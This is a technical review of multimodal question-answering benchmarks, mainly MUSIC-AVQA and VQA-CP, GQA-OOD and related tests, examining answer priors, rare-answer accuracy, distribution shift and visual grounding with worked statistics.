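# Testing multimodal question-answering models on rare answers and shifted data: accuracy, calibration and confidence

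## Audio-visual question answering and its uneven answers

Multimodal question answering means answering questions in ordinary language about material other than text, such as a photograph, a video or a sound recording. Researchers use it to measure how well a system connects words with pictures and sounds, because questions can be about almost any detail and a program can mark short answers. A known weakness of this measurement is that some answers are much more common than others, so a system can score well by learning which answer usually goes with each question, while making little use of the picture or sound.

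In the image version, the input is one picture and one question. Given a photograph of a street musician with an accordion and the question "What kind of musical instrument is it?", a system should answer "accordion". In audio-visual question answering (AVQA), the input is a question and a video with its soundtrack. *Learning to Answer Questions in Dynamic Audio-Visual Scenarios* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an ensemble and the question "Which clarinet makes the sound first?" Answering requires both sound and pictures, because the pictures alone do not show who began, and a single-channel recording does not reveal whether the first note came from the left or the right. The project's web page gives a harder example: "What is the left instrument of the second sounding instrument?" Here a system must find the second instrument to sound, a flute, then name the instrument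 to its left, a guzheng (a Chinese zither).

Many AVQA systems are classifiers over a fixed list of answers. The network turns the video, the sound and the question into a score s_k for each answer k on the list. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j), and the system outputs the answer with the highest probability. Training raises the probability of the correct answer in each training example, and the network can learn any regularity that helps with this, including how often each answer occurs.

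A generative model instead writes its answer piece by piece and is not limited to the list. Dehdashti (2026) describes such a system in *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B*. Its language model produces at most five tokens (words or parts of words) per answer. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, ignoring capitalization and punctuation, so "a pair" would be marked wrong where the reference is "two". If a model has not been trained on the dataset, a low score may partly reflect the format of its answers.

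### The MUSIC-AVQA dataset

The audio-visual tests build on MUSIC-AVQA, the dataset that Li and colleagues released with their paper. *Music Audio-Visual Question Answering Requires Specialized Multimodal Designs* (You, Diao and colleagues, 2025) traces two later datasets, MUSIC-AVQA v2.0 and MUSIC-AVQA-R, back to it. Researchers still use the original version, as in most of the experiments in *Query-Guided Spatial-Temporal-Frequency Interaction for Music Audio-Visual Question Answering* (2026).

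MUSIC-AVQA contains 9,288 videos of musical performance, over 150 hours in total, covering 22 instruments. Of these, 7,422 are real performances from YouTube, cut to about a minute each. Li and colleagues made the rest synthetically by laying a second instrument's sound over a video, placing two videos side by side with sound from only one, or replacing the soundtrack with one from a different performance.

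The questions come from 33 templates with slots for an instrument, a position or an order. Annotators chose a template, filled the slots and picked the answer from a list of 42: the 22 instruments, 12 counting answers, 6 locations, and "yes" and "no". An answer was accepted once annotators had chosen it twice for the same question. Picking uniformly at random from the list would give the right answer about 2.4% of the time.

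Li and colleagues sort the templates into nine question types, according to the evidence a question requires and what it asks about. Audio questions are about counting or comparison, and visual questions are about counting or location. Audio-visual questions cover counting, comparison and location, and add two more types. Existential questions ask, for example, whether a sound belongs to a visible instrument, and temporal questions ask about the order in which instruments play. The label "counting" is loose, and also covers yes-or-no questions about whether an instrument is present.

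*Look, Listen, and Answer* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists 31,927 questions for training, 4,568 for validation (checking a model during development) and 9,129 for testing. The original paper lists slightly more in each split (32,087, 4,595 and 9,185), a total difference of 243 questions.

Dehdashti points out that the official training and test splits share source videos, so a test score measures success on new questions, not on new videos. The overlap may be nearly total. Each video has about five questions, and about 70% of all questions are in the training split. If Li and colleagues assigned questions to the splits independently at random, the probability that a test question's video also has a question in training is 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 99%. A system could learn from a training question that a clip contains a cello and a piano, then use this to answer a test question about the same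 clip. When Dehdashti ran the experiments, about 20% of the videos were no longer available for download, which left 7,402 test questions, so recent scores are not always based on the same test set.

### Answer priors

An answer prior is how often each answer occurs for a given kind of question. Liu, Dong and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Data Bias in MUSIC-AVQA*, counted the answers for each question template. They called a template biased if one answer made up more than 60% of the total when only two answers were possible, or more than 50% when more were possible. By that standard, 15 of the 33 templates were biased, across seven of the nine question types. The table shows one template for each type, with example instruments filled in.

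| Task | Question type | Example question | Commonest answer to the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | Counting | Is there a cello sound? | "yes", 76.0% |
| Audio | Comparative | Is the violin playing longer than the piano? | "no", 68% |
| Visual | Counting | Is there a flute in the entire video? | "yes", 78.4% |
| Visual | Location | Where is the performance? | "indoor", 72.6% |
| Audio-visual | Existential | Is this sound from the instrument in the video? | "yes", 90% |
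| Audio-visual | Counting | How many instruments are sounding in the video? | one number, over 50% |
| Audio-visual | Temporal | Which violin makes the sound first? | "simultaneously", 74% |
| Audio-visual | Location | Is the first sound coming from the left instrument? | no marked skew |
| Audio-visual | Comparative | Is the instrument on the left louder than the instrument on the right? | no marked skew |

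When asked whether the sound comes from the visible instrument, a system could always answer "yes" without using the video and be right nine times in ten.

An experiment in the original paper gives an idea of what such regularities are worth over the whole test. The model that Li and colleagues propose, which later papers call STG (for spatio-temporal grounding), has one component that matches sounds to regions of the picture and another that picks out the moments relevant to the question. The full model answered 71.52% of the test questions correctly. A stripped version that received only the question, with neither picture nor sound, still answered 54.09% correctly. (The running text of the paper has 54.90%; Ma and colleagues cite the lower figure, which is the one in the results table.)

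The full model's lead over the question-only version was much larger on visual questions than on audio ones. On visual questions the full model scored 74.00% and the question-only version 44.42%, a gap of nearly 30 points. On audio questions they scored 74.06% and 65.19%, a gap of under 9 points. Adding the soundtrack to the question-only version raised its score on audio questions only to 67.78%, while adding the pictures instead raised it to 68.76%. Sound therefore added less than three points on questions meant to test hearing, slightly less than the pictures did. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of telling similar instruments apart in a mixture of sounds, when they are easy to tell apart by sight.

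The 54.09% figure measures how much a model could gain from the question without looking or listening. It is not the share of questions that the full model guesses, since the full model might answer many of the same questions from the video. Some of the gain is also legitimate, because anyone who understands "Is there a voiceover?" knows that the answer is "yes" or "no", and this alone lifts a blind guess from 2.4% to 50%. Ma and colleagues suggest that existing models do exploit the wording, by memorising links such as the one between the words "Is" and "Playing" and the answer "Yes". The question-only score is compatible with that, but establishing it requires test questions on which the usual answer is wrong.

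Such questions are in the minority because the distribution of answers is long-tailed, meaning that a few answers are very common and many are rare. Ma and colleagues plotted the answer counts for each question type and found this pattern in all of them. Among audio-visual location questions, for instance, "congas" is far rarer than "yes". Questions with common answers form the head of the distribution and those with rare answers form the tail, though the cutoff between them is a convention.

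Overall accuracy is an average over the two, weighted by their size. If a share h of the questions belongs to the head, then

overall accuracy = h × head accuracy + (1 − h) × tail accuracy.

In the template that asks which violin sounds first, 74% of the answers are "simultaneously". A system that always gives this answer scores 74%, but fails on every video in which one player starts before the others. A second system that uses both the video and the audio, and is right 70% of the time whatever the correct answer, would score four points lower. When common answers make up this much of the test, getting every rare answer wrong lowers a model's score by only 26 points, and modest gains on the common answers can make up much of that loss.

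Accuracy also doesn't take into account the confidence score a model gives each answer, which should express how likely the answer is to be correct. *Knowing When to Answer* (Tran, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that QA-TIGER, a recent AVQA model with over 77% accuracy on MUSIC-AVQA, could answer only about 14% of the questions if it had to abstain often enough to keep its error rate at 1%.

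### Four kinds of distribution shift

An AVQA example consists of a video v, a soundtrack a, a question q and an answer y. Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution p(v, a, q, y) of the training data and that of the test data. The label "out-of-distribution" is therefore vague unless one specifies which part of the distribution differs. Discussions of AVQA often conflate four shifts that can occur separately and that test different abilities.

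A shift in answer frequency changes how often each answer goes with a kind of question, but not the performances or the wording. For example, 90% of the correct answers might be "yes" in training, while half are "no" in the test. This shift lowers the accuracy of a system that relies on the prior, but not necessarily that of a system that works from the video. Ma and colleagues obtain such a shift without collecting new videos by leaving the training data skewed and scoring the rare answers in the test set separately. Rare answers can also be harder, though. Nine players are both less common than two and harder to count, so a low score on rare answers does not by itself prove that a model relies on priors.

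A shift in question wording changes q but keeps its meaning. The questions generated from the 33 templates use only 93 distinct words, which makes it easy for a model to tie answers to exact strings. Ma and colleagues paraphrased the test questions, so that "Which is the musical instrument that sounds at the same time as the pipa?" (a Chinese lute) also appears as "What instrument is playing simultaneously with the pipa?" They also score rare answers separately. If a model does worse on this dataset than on the original test, the cause may be the new wording, the change in how much each answer counts, or both. Comparing common and rare answers within the new dataset comes closer to isolating the effect of answer frequency, because the questions in both groups are paraphrased.

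The kind of scene or sound can change too. You and colleagues contrast a dog's isolated bark, which is easy to detect and match with the animal on screen, with the continuous, overlapping sounds of an ensemble. A model trained on concerts might be asked about kitchens and streets, as in the 57,015 everyday videos of *AVQA A Dataset for Audio Visual Question Answering on Videos* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022). That would not isolate the effect of scene shift either, because the everyday dataset, as Liu and colleagues note, is multiple-choice and includes questions about causes and purposes. The questions and the answer format would therefore change along with the scenes. The official MUSIC-AVQA test involves hardly any shift of this sort, because its videos also appear in training.

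Finally, the quality of the evidence can change even when the scene is familiar. The picture may be blurred, the sound may be noisy or missing, or the two may not belong together. Tran and colleagues observe that sound and picture can each look ordinary alone but be difficult in combination if they are weakly aligned or in conflict. Whether such a clip counts as shifted depends on the training data. The synthetic videos in MUSIC-AVQA include swapped soundtracks, so a mismatch is difficult but not new for a model trained on them. When a question is paraphrased or its answer is rare, the correct answer can still be recovered from the video. If the soundtrack is lost, however, there may be no way to tell which clarinet played first, and the most one can expect of the model is that it reports low confidence or declines to answer.

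## Image question tests that separate common from rare answers

Years before MUSIC-AVQA appeared, researchers in visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering questions about photographs, were building tests on which the usual answer is often wrong. They first tried making the answer frequencies differ between the training and test data. After researchers found problems with that approach, another group kept the training data unchanged and scored the rare answers separately.

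### VQA-CP: different answers in training and test

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) observed in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* that models tended to answer "2" to any question beginning "How many" and "white" to any question about color. Randomly dividing questions into training and test sets rewards this habit, because each type of question has the same distribution of answers, or prior, in both sets. Agrawal and colleagues therefore rearranged an existing dataset, VQA v2, into VQA-CP v2 (for "changing priors"), so that the priors differ between training and test.

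They pooled the labelled questions and grouped them by opening words and answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" went into the same group when both had the answer "white", but the dog question with the answer "black" went into a different one. An algorithm then assigned each whole group to either training or test, so that no pairing of question type and answer occurred in both. The test set received about a third of the data. The algorithm chose training groups that covered the test vocabulary. About 99% of the distinct content words in the test questions also occur in training questions, and the 1,000 most common training answers cover about 96% of the test answers. All the photographs come from the same source. In the companion split of the older VQA v1 dataset, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test.

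Every model that Agrawal and colleagues tested did much worse on the new split. A network that received only the question fell from 43.01% on VQA v2 to 15.95% on VQA-CP v2. Stacked Attention Networks (SAN), a widely used model at the time, fell from 52.02% to 24.96%, and the winner of the 2016 VQA competition fell from 59.71% to 36.33%. On yes-or-no questions in the new split, SAN and the competition winner scored 38.35% and 41.01%, below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. A learned preference for the wrong answer would explain scores below chance, whereas poor image recognition alone would not.

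The drop shows what these networks learn when the training data offers a strong prior. VQA v2 weakens priors by pairing each question with two similar pictures that call for different answers. The VQA-CP split makes the priors strong again, and the models in the comparison were newly trained on it. The drop therefore does not measure how much models trained on the original VQA v2 rely on priors.

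### Three faults in the use of VQA-CP

VQA-CP became the standard test of whether a model resists priors, and many groups designed training methods for it. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found three faults in how these groups used it.

The first is that most methods exploited knowledge of how the split was made. For a given question type, the answer frequencies in the test are roughly the inverse of those in training. Suppose that 90% of the training answers for one type are "yes" and 10% are "no", and that the test reverses this. A program that answers at random, with a 90% chance of "no", will be right on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the test questions. Teney and colleagues built such a program, which weights each answer by the inverse of its training frequency and doesn't use the image. It scored 83.25% on yes-or-no questions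 and 49.30% on number questions, compared with 72.78% and 31.12% for the best published methods in their comparison. It scored 0.02% on all remaining questions, which have too many possible answers for this method to work.

Teney and colleagues obtained a similar effect with a real model, UpDown (also written UpDn or BUTD), which detects the objects in a picture and weights them by their relevance to the question. They trained it in the normal way, then replaced its top answer to every test question with its second choice. Its yes-or-no accuracy rose from 42.98% to 82.44%, because the second choice on such a question is normally the opposite answer. Its overall accuracy rose slightly, from 38.82% to 40.61%. On questions resembling the training data, the same change cut accuracy from 64.73% to 30.90%.

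The second fault is that VQA-CP has no official validation split, so most groups chose their settings by looking at test scores. Teney and colleagues show the consequences with a simple training penalty that discourages a model from giving the correct answer when it sees a random picture. The model scores 55.37% overall when they choose the penalty's strength by overall test accuracy, but 51.15% when they choose it by accuracy on questions that are neither yes-or-no nor number questions. The extra four points come entirely from yes-or-no and number questions, and the higher-scoring model is nearly two points worse on the rest.

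Third, researchers usually reported in-distribution accuracy by training a second copy of the model on VQA v2, which hid how much accuracy the original copy lost on ordinary data in exchange for such gains. The second copy has hardly any prior to invert, so its accuracy drops little. With the stronger penalty, it scored only 2.7 points below plain UpDown on VQA v2. But when Teney and colleagues held back 8,000 of the VQA-CP training questions and tested the original copy on them, it scored 10.5 points below plain UpDown. They recommend that anyone still using VQA-CP hold out such a set and look mainly at questions that are neither yes-or-no nor number questions.

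### How GQA-OOD defines a rare answer

*Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) introduces GQA-OOD, a benchmark that avoids these faults. It is based on GQA, a collection of about 1.7 million questions on real photographs. A program generated the questions from scene graphs, structured lists of the objects in a picture, their attributes and the relations between them. GQA-OOD keeps GQA's training set and changes only the validation and test data. Researchers can therefore score one trained model both in and out of distribution, and tune it on validation questions that contain the shift.

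The first of the three construction steps uses GQA's local groups, each of which combines a kind of question with its subject. Questions about the color of roses and the color of violets are in separate groups, so "red" can be a common answer in one and a rare one in the other. VQA-CP groups questions by their opening words, so it would treat both as "What color" questions. The GQA validation split has about 132,000 questions in about 37,000 local groups.

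The second step keeps only groups with clearly uneven answers. If a group has d different answers and answer i accounts for a share p_i of its questions, its normalised entropy is

ē = −(Σ p_i log p_i) / log d.

The value ē equals 1 when all answers are equally frequent and approaches 0 as one answer's share approaches 100%. Kervadec and colleagues keep a group if ē is below 0.9.

The third step divides the answers in each remaining group into a head and a tail. An answer belongs to the tail if its count is at most α times the average count per answer in the group, and to the head otherwise. The standard setting is α = 1.2.

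Suppose an invented group of 100 questions about the color of roses has 60 answers "red", 20 "white", 10 "pink", 6 "yellow" and 4 "blue". The entropy is about 1.156 and log 5 is about 1.609, so ē is about 0.72 and the group is kept. The average count is 20, so the threshold at α = 1.2 is 24. "Red" is the only head answer, with 60 questions, and the other four answers account for the 40 tail questions. The standard tail is not limited to rare answers, since it includes "white", whose count equals the average. Lowering α to 0.5 reduces the threshold to 10 and leaves 20 tail questions, with the answers "pink", "yellow" and "blue". At α = 0.3, only the 10 questions with the answers "yellow" and "blue" remain.

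For a group with two possible answers, the normalised entropy ē is below 0.9 only if one answer accounts for about 68% or more of the questions. A yes-or-no group split 60 to 40 has a normalised entropy of 0.97, so GQA-OOD excludes all its questions, including those with the less common answer. Groups with many possible answers are more likely to be lopsided, so open questions make up a larger share of GQA-OOD than of GQA.

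After these steps, the validation split has 51,045 questions, of which 17,163 are in the tail. The test split has 1,733 head and 1,063 tail questions. Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that questions written by a program have a limited vocabulary and artificial syntax, and that GQA covers only 70% of the answers in VQA v2.

### Does tail accuracy detect reliance on priors?

Kervadec and colleagues checked their measure by training two versions of UpDown. One learned from the standard GQA training set, whose makers had smoothed the answer frequencies, and the other from the raw, more skewed set. Because the raw set is ten times larger, they split it into ten parts and averaged the results. If tail accuracy reflects learned priors, it should separate the two versions more clearly than overall accuracy does.

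The version trained on raw data did slightly worse than the other overall and noticeably worse on rare answers, as expected from the skew in its training data. Its overall accuracy was 59.8%, against 60.7% for the other version, a relative difference of 1.4%. On the tail it scored 41.9% against 45.4%. With the narrowest definition of the tail, the scores were 18.3% and 24.6%, a relative difference of 25.7%. The gap grew less sharply in percentage points, from 0.9 to 6.3, because part of the growth in the relative difference comes from dividing by lower scores.

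Kervadec and colleagues then tested a range of models on the smaller split, all trained on the smoothed data.

| Model | Description | Head accuracy | Tail accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question prior | Always gives the commonest training answer for a broad kind of question | 24.1% | 17.8% | 6.3 |
| LSTM | Neural network that receives only the question | 34.8% | 24.0% | 10.8 |
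| UpDown | Weights detected objects by relevance to the question | 49.1% | 42.1% | 7.0 |
| BAN4 | Relates words to objects in several steps | 51.9% | 47.2% | 4.7 |
| MCAN | Transformer, the network design behind current language models | 53.4% | 46.5% | 6.9 |
| MMN | Assembles small modules to suit the question | 55.5% | 48.0% | 7.5 |
| LXMERT | Transformer first trained on about nine million pairs of pictures and text | 57.7% | 49.8% | 7.9 |

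The question-only LSTM still answers 24.0% of tail questions correctly. Some of its guesses succeed because many groups have only a few plausible answers and the standard tail includes answers of average frequency. LXMERT, the best model, is 22.9 points ahead of the LSTM on head questions and 25.8 points ahead on tail questions. The image therefore helps at least as much with rare answers as with common ones, so LXMERT is doing much more than relying on priors. Its accuracy is still 7.9 points lower on tail questions than on head questions. Sampling error is about 1.5 points for each tail score, so this gap is well established, but LXMERT's 1.8-point lead over MMN is not.

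One tail question in the benchmark is "What is the man on?", with the reference answer "bridge". LXMERT answered correctly, but the LSTM answered "skateboard", UpDown and MCAN answered "bike", and BAN4 and MMN answered "bicycle". These errors seem to come from a prior toward common answers. They also show a problem with scoring rare answers, because a man can be on a bicycle and a bridge at the same time. If a question has two true answers and the reference is the less common one, a model that gives the other is marked wrong even though it didn't misread the picture.

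The gap widens as the definition of the tail narrows. On the validation split, when α is low enough that only the rarest answers remain, all the models that work from ordinary pictures score about 30 points below their overall accuracy. Kervadec and colleagues also counted how often a model gave a head answer when the correct answer was in the tail. LXMERT did so on 25% of tail questions at α = 1.2 and on 42% at α = 0.3. This count shows that many of the wrong answers are head answers, which a low score alone does not show.

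The model may still have used the picture in those cases. If a blurred rose could be red or blue, "red" is the better guess even after a careful look, because red roses are far more common. A model with perfectly calibrated confidence can show a head-tail gap for the same reason.

A high score on VQA-CP does not guarantee high tail accuracy on GQA-OOD. In the same study, the debiasing method with the highest VQA-CP score, 52.0%, had a tail accuracy of 32.2% on GQA-OOD, about ten points below plain UpDown.

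### A model with perfect vision

To find out how much of the gap comes from poor recognition, Kervadec and colleagues trained a small Transformer that receives the objects, attributes and relations listed in the GQA annotations, so it does not have to recognise them from image features. Its accuracy hardly changes as the tail definition narrows, and it shows no comparable rise in head answers to tail questions. The object annotations exist only for the training and validation splits, so the model has no test score.

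The group repeated the comparison in *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?* (Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues, 2021), this time against a model of the same small size that works from detected objects. A later survey, *Visual Question Answering* (2023), estimates from the plotted curves that the perfect-vision model scored nearly 90% on common questions and about 80% on infrequent ones, while the ordinary model scored nearly 60% and about 22%.

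Kervadec and colleagues conclude that uncertain vision is the main obstacle. Object detectors often miss or mislabel the object a question is about, and when the answer can't be found in a model's input, training favors learning the prior instead. The control supports this account, since the perfect-vision model was trained on the same skewed answers and did not come to depend on them. This is also evidence that a network of this kind does not inevitably absorb the prior in its training data.

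However, this control is unusually favourable. GQA's questions were generated from the same annotations that the model receives, so the input includes the facts from which the program derived the answer. Answering becomes close to looking up an entry in a table, and a prior adds little. The flat curve shows that removing visual uncertainty removes most of the gap, but it does not show how much a better but imperfect detector would remove.

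In a further experiment, the group initialized a model that works from real pictures with the weights of a perfect-vision model and continued training. Tail accuracy on GQA-OOD rose from 42.9% to 48.5%, which they present as evidence that the transferred knowledge concerns reasoning. But head accuracy rose slightly more, from 49.5% to 55.5%, so the gap stayed at about seven points. In a follow-up, *Supervising the Transfer of Reasoning Patterns in VQA*, Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2021) report that much of what the perfect-vision model learns is lost in the transfer.

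### Does a correct rare answer show reasoning?

Besides measuring accuracy, Kervadec and colleagues propose calling a model's behaviour "reasoning" when it correctly gives a rare answer, and "biased" when it wrongly gives a common answer in place of a rare one. For these labels they use a stricter tail (α below 0.7), with a borderline zone above it. By this rule, LXMERT's behaviour counts as reasoning on 11.6% of the GQA-OOD validation questions. They argue that priors favour common answers, so a model that correctly gives a rare one must have combined the words of the question with the objects in the picture. They call the rule a proxy, and in the 2021 paper they admit that they have no formal proof that their perfect-vision model reasons.

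A model that gives an answer other than the usual one may not have derived it from the relevant objects. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, test for visual grounding, which means basing an answer on the parts of the picture that the question concerns. They run each question three times: with all the detected objects, with only the objects that the annotations mark as relevant, and with only the irrelevant ones. A question counts as well grounded if the model keeps its original answer when given only the relevant objects and changes it when given only the irrelevant ones.

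Most correct answers fail this test. On ordinary GQA questions, 15.76% of UpDown's answers were correct and well grounded, and 42.23% were correct but badly grounded, so only about 27% of its correct answers passed. The share was a little under a third for MCAN and MMN. UpDown still answered 44.32% of the questions correctly with all relevant objects removed, compared with 57.99% when none were removed.

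These numbers probably understate how often models use the right objects, especially for common answers. If a model correctly uses a rose to answer "red" but would have guessed "red" without it, removing the rose leaves the answer unchanged and the question counts as badly grounded. Reich and colleagues mention another source of error. For a question about the color of a footballer's shirt, the annotations may mark only one player as relevant, so his teammates in the same shirt remain in the picture after he is removed.

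The first of these problems affects rare answers less, because a guess from the prior seldom matches them. Results under a shift in answer frequency are therefore more relevant. Reich and colleagues used GQA-101k, which splits GQA questions the way VQA-CP does. It is a different test from GQA-OOD, but both contain questions whose usual training answer is wrong. UpDown's accuracy fell from 51.4% in-distribution to 30.8% under the shift.

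Converting their ratios of correct to incorrect answers into percentages shows how grounding and accuracy are related:

| UpDown on GQA-101k | Well-grounded questions answered correctly | Badly grounded questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | about 57% | about 53% |
| Under the shift | about 44% | about 30% |

Good grounding is associated with an advantage of about 5 points on familiar data and 13 or 14 points under the shift. The larger advantage under the shift would be expected if badly grounded answers rely on priors that stop working. It also gives some support to Kervadec and colleagues, because answers that stay correct under a shift depend more, as a group, on the relevant objects.

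The inference is much weaker for individual answers. Only about 19% of the shifted questions were well grounded, so the badly grounded majority still supplied most of the correct answers. About a quarter of UpDown's correct answers under the shift passed the grounding test, compared with about 45% for VLR, a symbolic system designed to prioritise grounding. VLR's accuracy did not fall under the shift (55.6% in-distribution, 56.4% shifted). A correct answer that goes against the training prior can therefore come with good or bad grounding, so it is not enough to show that the model reasoned on that question.

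Better grounding also does not guarantee better accuracy on shifted data. A training method called VisFIS raised the share of well-grounded questions for UpDown from about 19% to 25% under the shift, but accuracy rose by less than three points, to 33.4%. Kervadec and colleagues recount an earlier finding by Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan that methods that train a model to attend to the regions people consider relevant did well on VQA-CP, but directing the model to random regions worked at least as well.

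### Shortcuts that involve the picture

Regularities in pictures can help a model answer correctly from irrelevant objects. For example, a racket suggests tennis, whatever the question is. Head and tail splits based on the question do not control for such cues, so Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) built a test around them, VQA-CounterExamples (VQA-CE), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*.

They described every VQA v2 training example as a set containing the words of the question, the labels of the detected objects and the answer. A search algorithm then found combinations that recur at least about eight times, and kept each one as a rule if its answer was correct in at least 30% of the training examples that matched the rest of the combination. This produced about 1.12 million rules, about 90% of which combine words with objects. One rule predicts "tennis" whenever the question contains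 "what" and "sport" and the picture contains a racket. It is right in 98% of the 667 matching training examples, but fails on a validation question about the sports field in the background, where the answer is "soccer".

Dancette and colleagues then sorted the validation questions into 63,298 counterexamples, for which every matching rule gives a wrong answer, and 147,681 questions for which at least one rule is right. Existing models need no retraining because only the scoring changes. UpDown scored 63.52% overall and 33.91% on the counterexamples. ViLBERT, a Transformer with additional training on captioned pictures, scored 67.77% and 39.24%. The best of seven debiasing methods raised UpDown's score on the counterexamples by only half a point.

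Some counterexamples have common answers, as "yes" and "no" remain among the 30 most frequent. The counterexamples are probably also harder for reasons other than shortcuts, because questions that none of a million rules answers correctly tend to involve unusual scenes or ambiguous wording. The fall of about 30 points therefore reflects both the models' reliance on shortcuts and the difficulty of the questions.

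In a second, more direct analysis, UpDown and ViLBERT gave the answer predicted by several rules on every matching question, even when that answer was wrong. One such rule predicts "skateboarding" when a skateboard is visible and the question contains "this", "what" and "sport". It matches 31 validation questions and is wrong on four, and both models answered "skateboarding" on those four too. Dancette and colleagues selected these rules because they agreed closely with the models' answers, so the examples show that this behaviour occurs but not how common it is.

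A classifier that only applies these rules scores about 22% on the older VQA-CP v2 benchmark, not far below SAN's 25%. Inverting the frequency of answers by question type evidently leaves many other shortcuts usable. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022) addresses more of them with VQA-VS, which has nine shifted test sets that each target a different shortcut. The sets overlap somewhat, so a low score on one may have more than one cause.

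Most of the models above date from before 2022, so scores for LXMERT or UpDown do not show how well current systems perform. Researchers continued to use GQA-OOD to test new training methods, such as the one Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2021) propose in *X-GGM*. Large vision-language models, which combine a language model with image input, still lose accuracy on other kinds of shifted data. In *OODBench* (2026), a Gemini model scores about 92% on in-distribution questions and about 76% and 67% on two shifted sets. Those sets do not separate common from rare answers within a question group, so the drop does not measure a head-tail gap.

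## Head and tail splits for audio-visual questions

In 2024 Ma and colleagues applied the GQA-OOD approach to audio-visual questions in a test called MUSIC-AVQA-R. They left the skewed training and validation questions of MUSIC-AVQA unchanged, reworded each test question many times and sorted the resulting questions into head and tail.

### The construction of MUSIC-AVQA-R

Ma and colleagues used QuillBot, an online paraphrasing tool, to produce 25 versions of each of the 9,129 test questions. Three senior students in information science voted on every version, and the researchers kept those that at least two approved. The final set has 211,572 questions, about 23 for each original, and uses 465 distinct words, compared with 93 in the original test. The videos and correct answers stay the same.

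Ma and colleagues report that 92.4% of the versions passed. They also report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.839, a measure of agreement between raters that corrects for chance, and take both numbers as signs of very high quality. Their own vote counts don't support the second number. All three annotators approved 164,219 versions, two approved 47,353, one approved 7,481 and none approved 9,172. Any two annotators therefore agreed about 84.0% of the time. But 86.9% of all votes were approvals, so chance alone would produce agreement in 0.869² + 0.131² ≈ 77.2% of cases, and kappa is

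(0.840 − 0.772) / (1 − 0.772) ≈ 0.30.

The published value seems to be the agreement rate before the correction. A kappa of 0.30 means that the annotators often disagreed about which rephrasings were bad. It does not mean that the rephrasings are generally bad, because kappa is often low when nearly all votes go the same way.

Some accepted rephrasings change what the question asks. One original question asks which musical instrument plays at the same time as the pipa. Six of the 16 accepted versions that Ma and colleagues print ask about a piece of music instead, such as "The pipa is being played, but what musical composition is that?" A classifier can still answer with an instrument, because its answer list contains no compositions. Few rephrasings can be unanswerable, since the large generative model that Dehdashti describes answers about 96% of a random subsample correctly.

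Ma and colleagues separated head from tail by grouping the questions into MUSIC-AVQA's nine question types and applying the GQA-OOD rule, which puts an answer in the tail if its count is at most 1.2 times the average answer count in its group. Where a type has only two possible answers, the less frequent one forms the tail. All existential questions with the answer "no" are therefore tail questions.

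The rule also excludes groups with nearly balanced answers (a normalised entropy of 0.9 or more). Ma and colleagues state this condition but apparently excluded no groups under it. Twenty-five versions of 9,129 questions make 228,225 candidates. Of these, 211,572 received at least two approvals, which is exactly the size of the final dataset. All nine types also appear in Ma and colleagues' counts in the published version of the paper.

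At least three types should have failed the test. The formula for overall accuracy, rearranged, gives the size of each head from the published scores:

head share = (overall − tail accuracy) / (head accuracy − tail accuracy).

For existential questions, the FCNLSTM model's scores imply that about 53% of answers are "yes", from (71.21 − 78.52) / (64.76 − 78.52), and 47% are "no", a split with a normalised entropy of 0.997. The two comparative types, also answered "yes" or "no", split about 56 to 44 and 51 to 49. These three types make up 29% of the dataset, and their "rare" answers are hardly rarer than their common ones.

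### Accuracy by question type

The table below gives the scores of five models. FCNLSTM receives the soundtrack and the question but no pictures. STG is the model from the original MUSIC-AVQA paper, and LAVisH builds on it by adding trainable parameters to pre-trained image networks. TSPM selects a limited number of video frames relevant to the question. *Question-Aware Gaussian Experts for Audio-Visual Question Answering* (2025) introduces QA-TIGER, which spreads seven bell-shaped weighting curves along the video and uses the question to decide how much each curve counts. The TSPM and QA-TIGER scores come from that paper, and the others come from Ma and colleagues.

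Each cell shows head accuracy, then tail accuracy, in percent. The last two rows average the types, weighted by size. This calculation reproduces each model's published overall accuracy.

| Question type | Tail share | FCNLSTM | STG | LAVisH | TSPM | QA-TIGER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio counting | 18% | 66.2 / 36.5 | 56.4 / 41.5 | 61.7 / 44.0 | 81.7 / 71.8 | 82.7 / 75.8 |
| Audio comparative | 44% | 64.8 / 51.1 | 62.3 / 57.6 | 65.1 / 60.4 | 67.7 / 49.6 | 71.8 / 43.1 |
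| Visual counting | 11% | 61.8 / 5.3 | 59.9 / 12.9 | 65.5 / 11.1 | 78.3 / 47.6 | 81.3 / 54.6 |
| Visual location | 51% | 54.9 / 51.1 | 64.3 / 54.0 | 70.2 / 64.7 | 80.6 / 73.2 | 84.8 / 75.6 |
| Audio-visual existential | 47% | 64.8 / 78.5 | 73.4 / 77.3 | 77.8 / 79.5 | 69.2 / 82.8 | 72.8 / 78.6 |
| Audio-visual counting | 32% | 62.7 / 7.2 | 48.3 / 8.4 | 49.9 / 14.9 | 77.1 / 38.6 | 76.7 / 33.6 |
| Audio-visual location | 19% | 46.7 / 57.3 | 35.4 / 40.5 | 41.8 / 41.2 | 42.2 / 57.4 | 48.2 / 64.7 |
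| Audio-visual comparative | 49% | 43.1 / 71.7 | 53.3 / 62.4 | 59.3 / 65.1 | 52.1 / 68.9 | 37.6 / 80.5 |
| Audio-visual temporal | 43% | 37.0 / 30.8 | 40.3 / 38.2 | 41.8 / 46.3 | 39.2 / 49.4 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
| All nine types | 35% | 56.8 / 49.0 | 54.7 / 49.1 | 59.4 / 54.3 | 67.8 / 63.6 | 68.8 / 66.5 |
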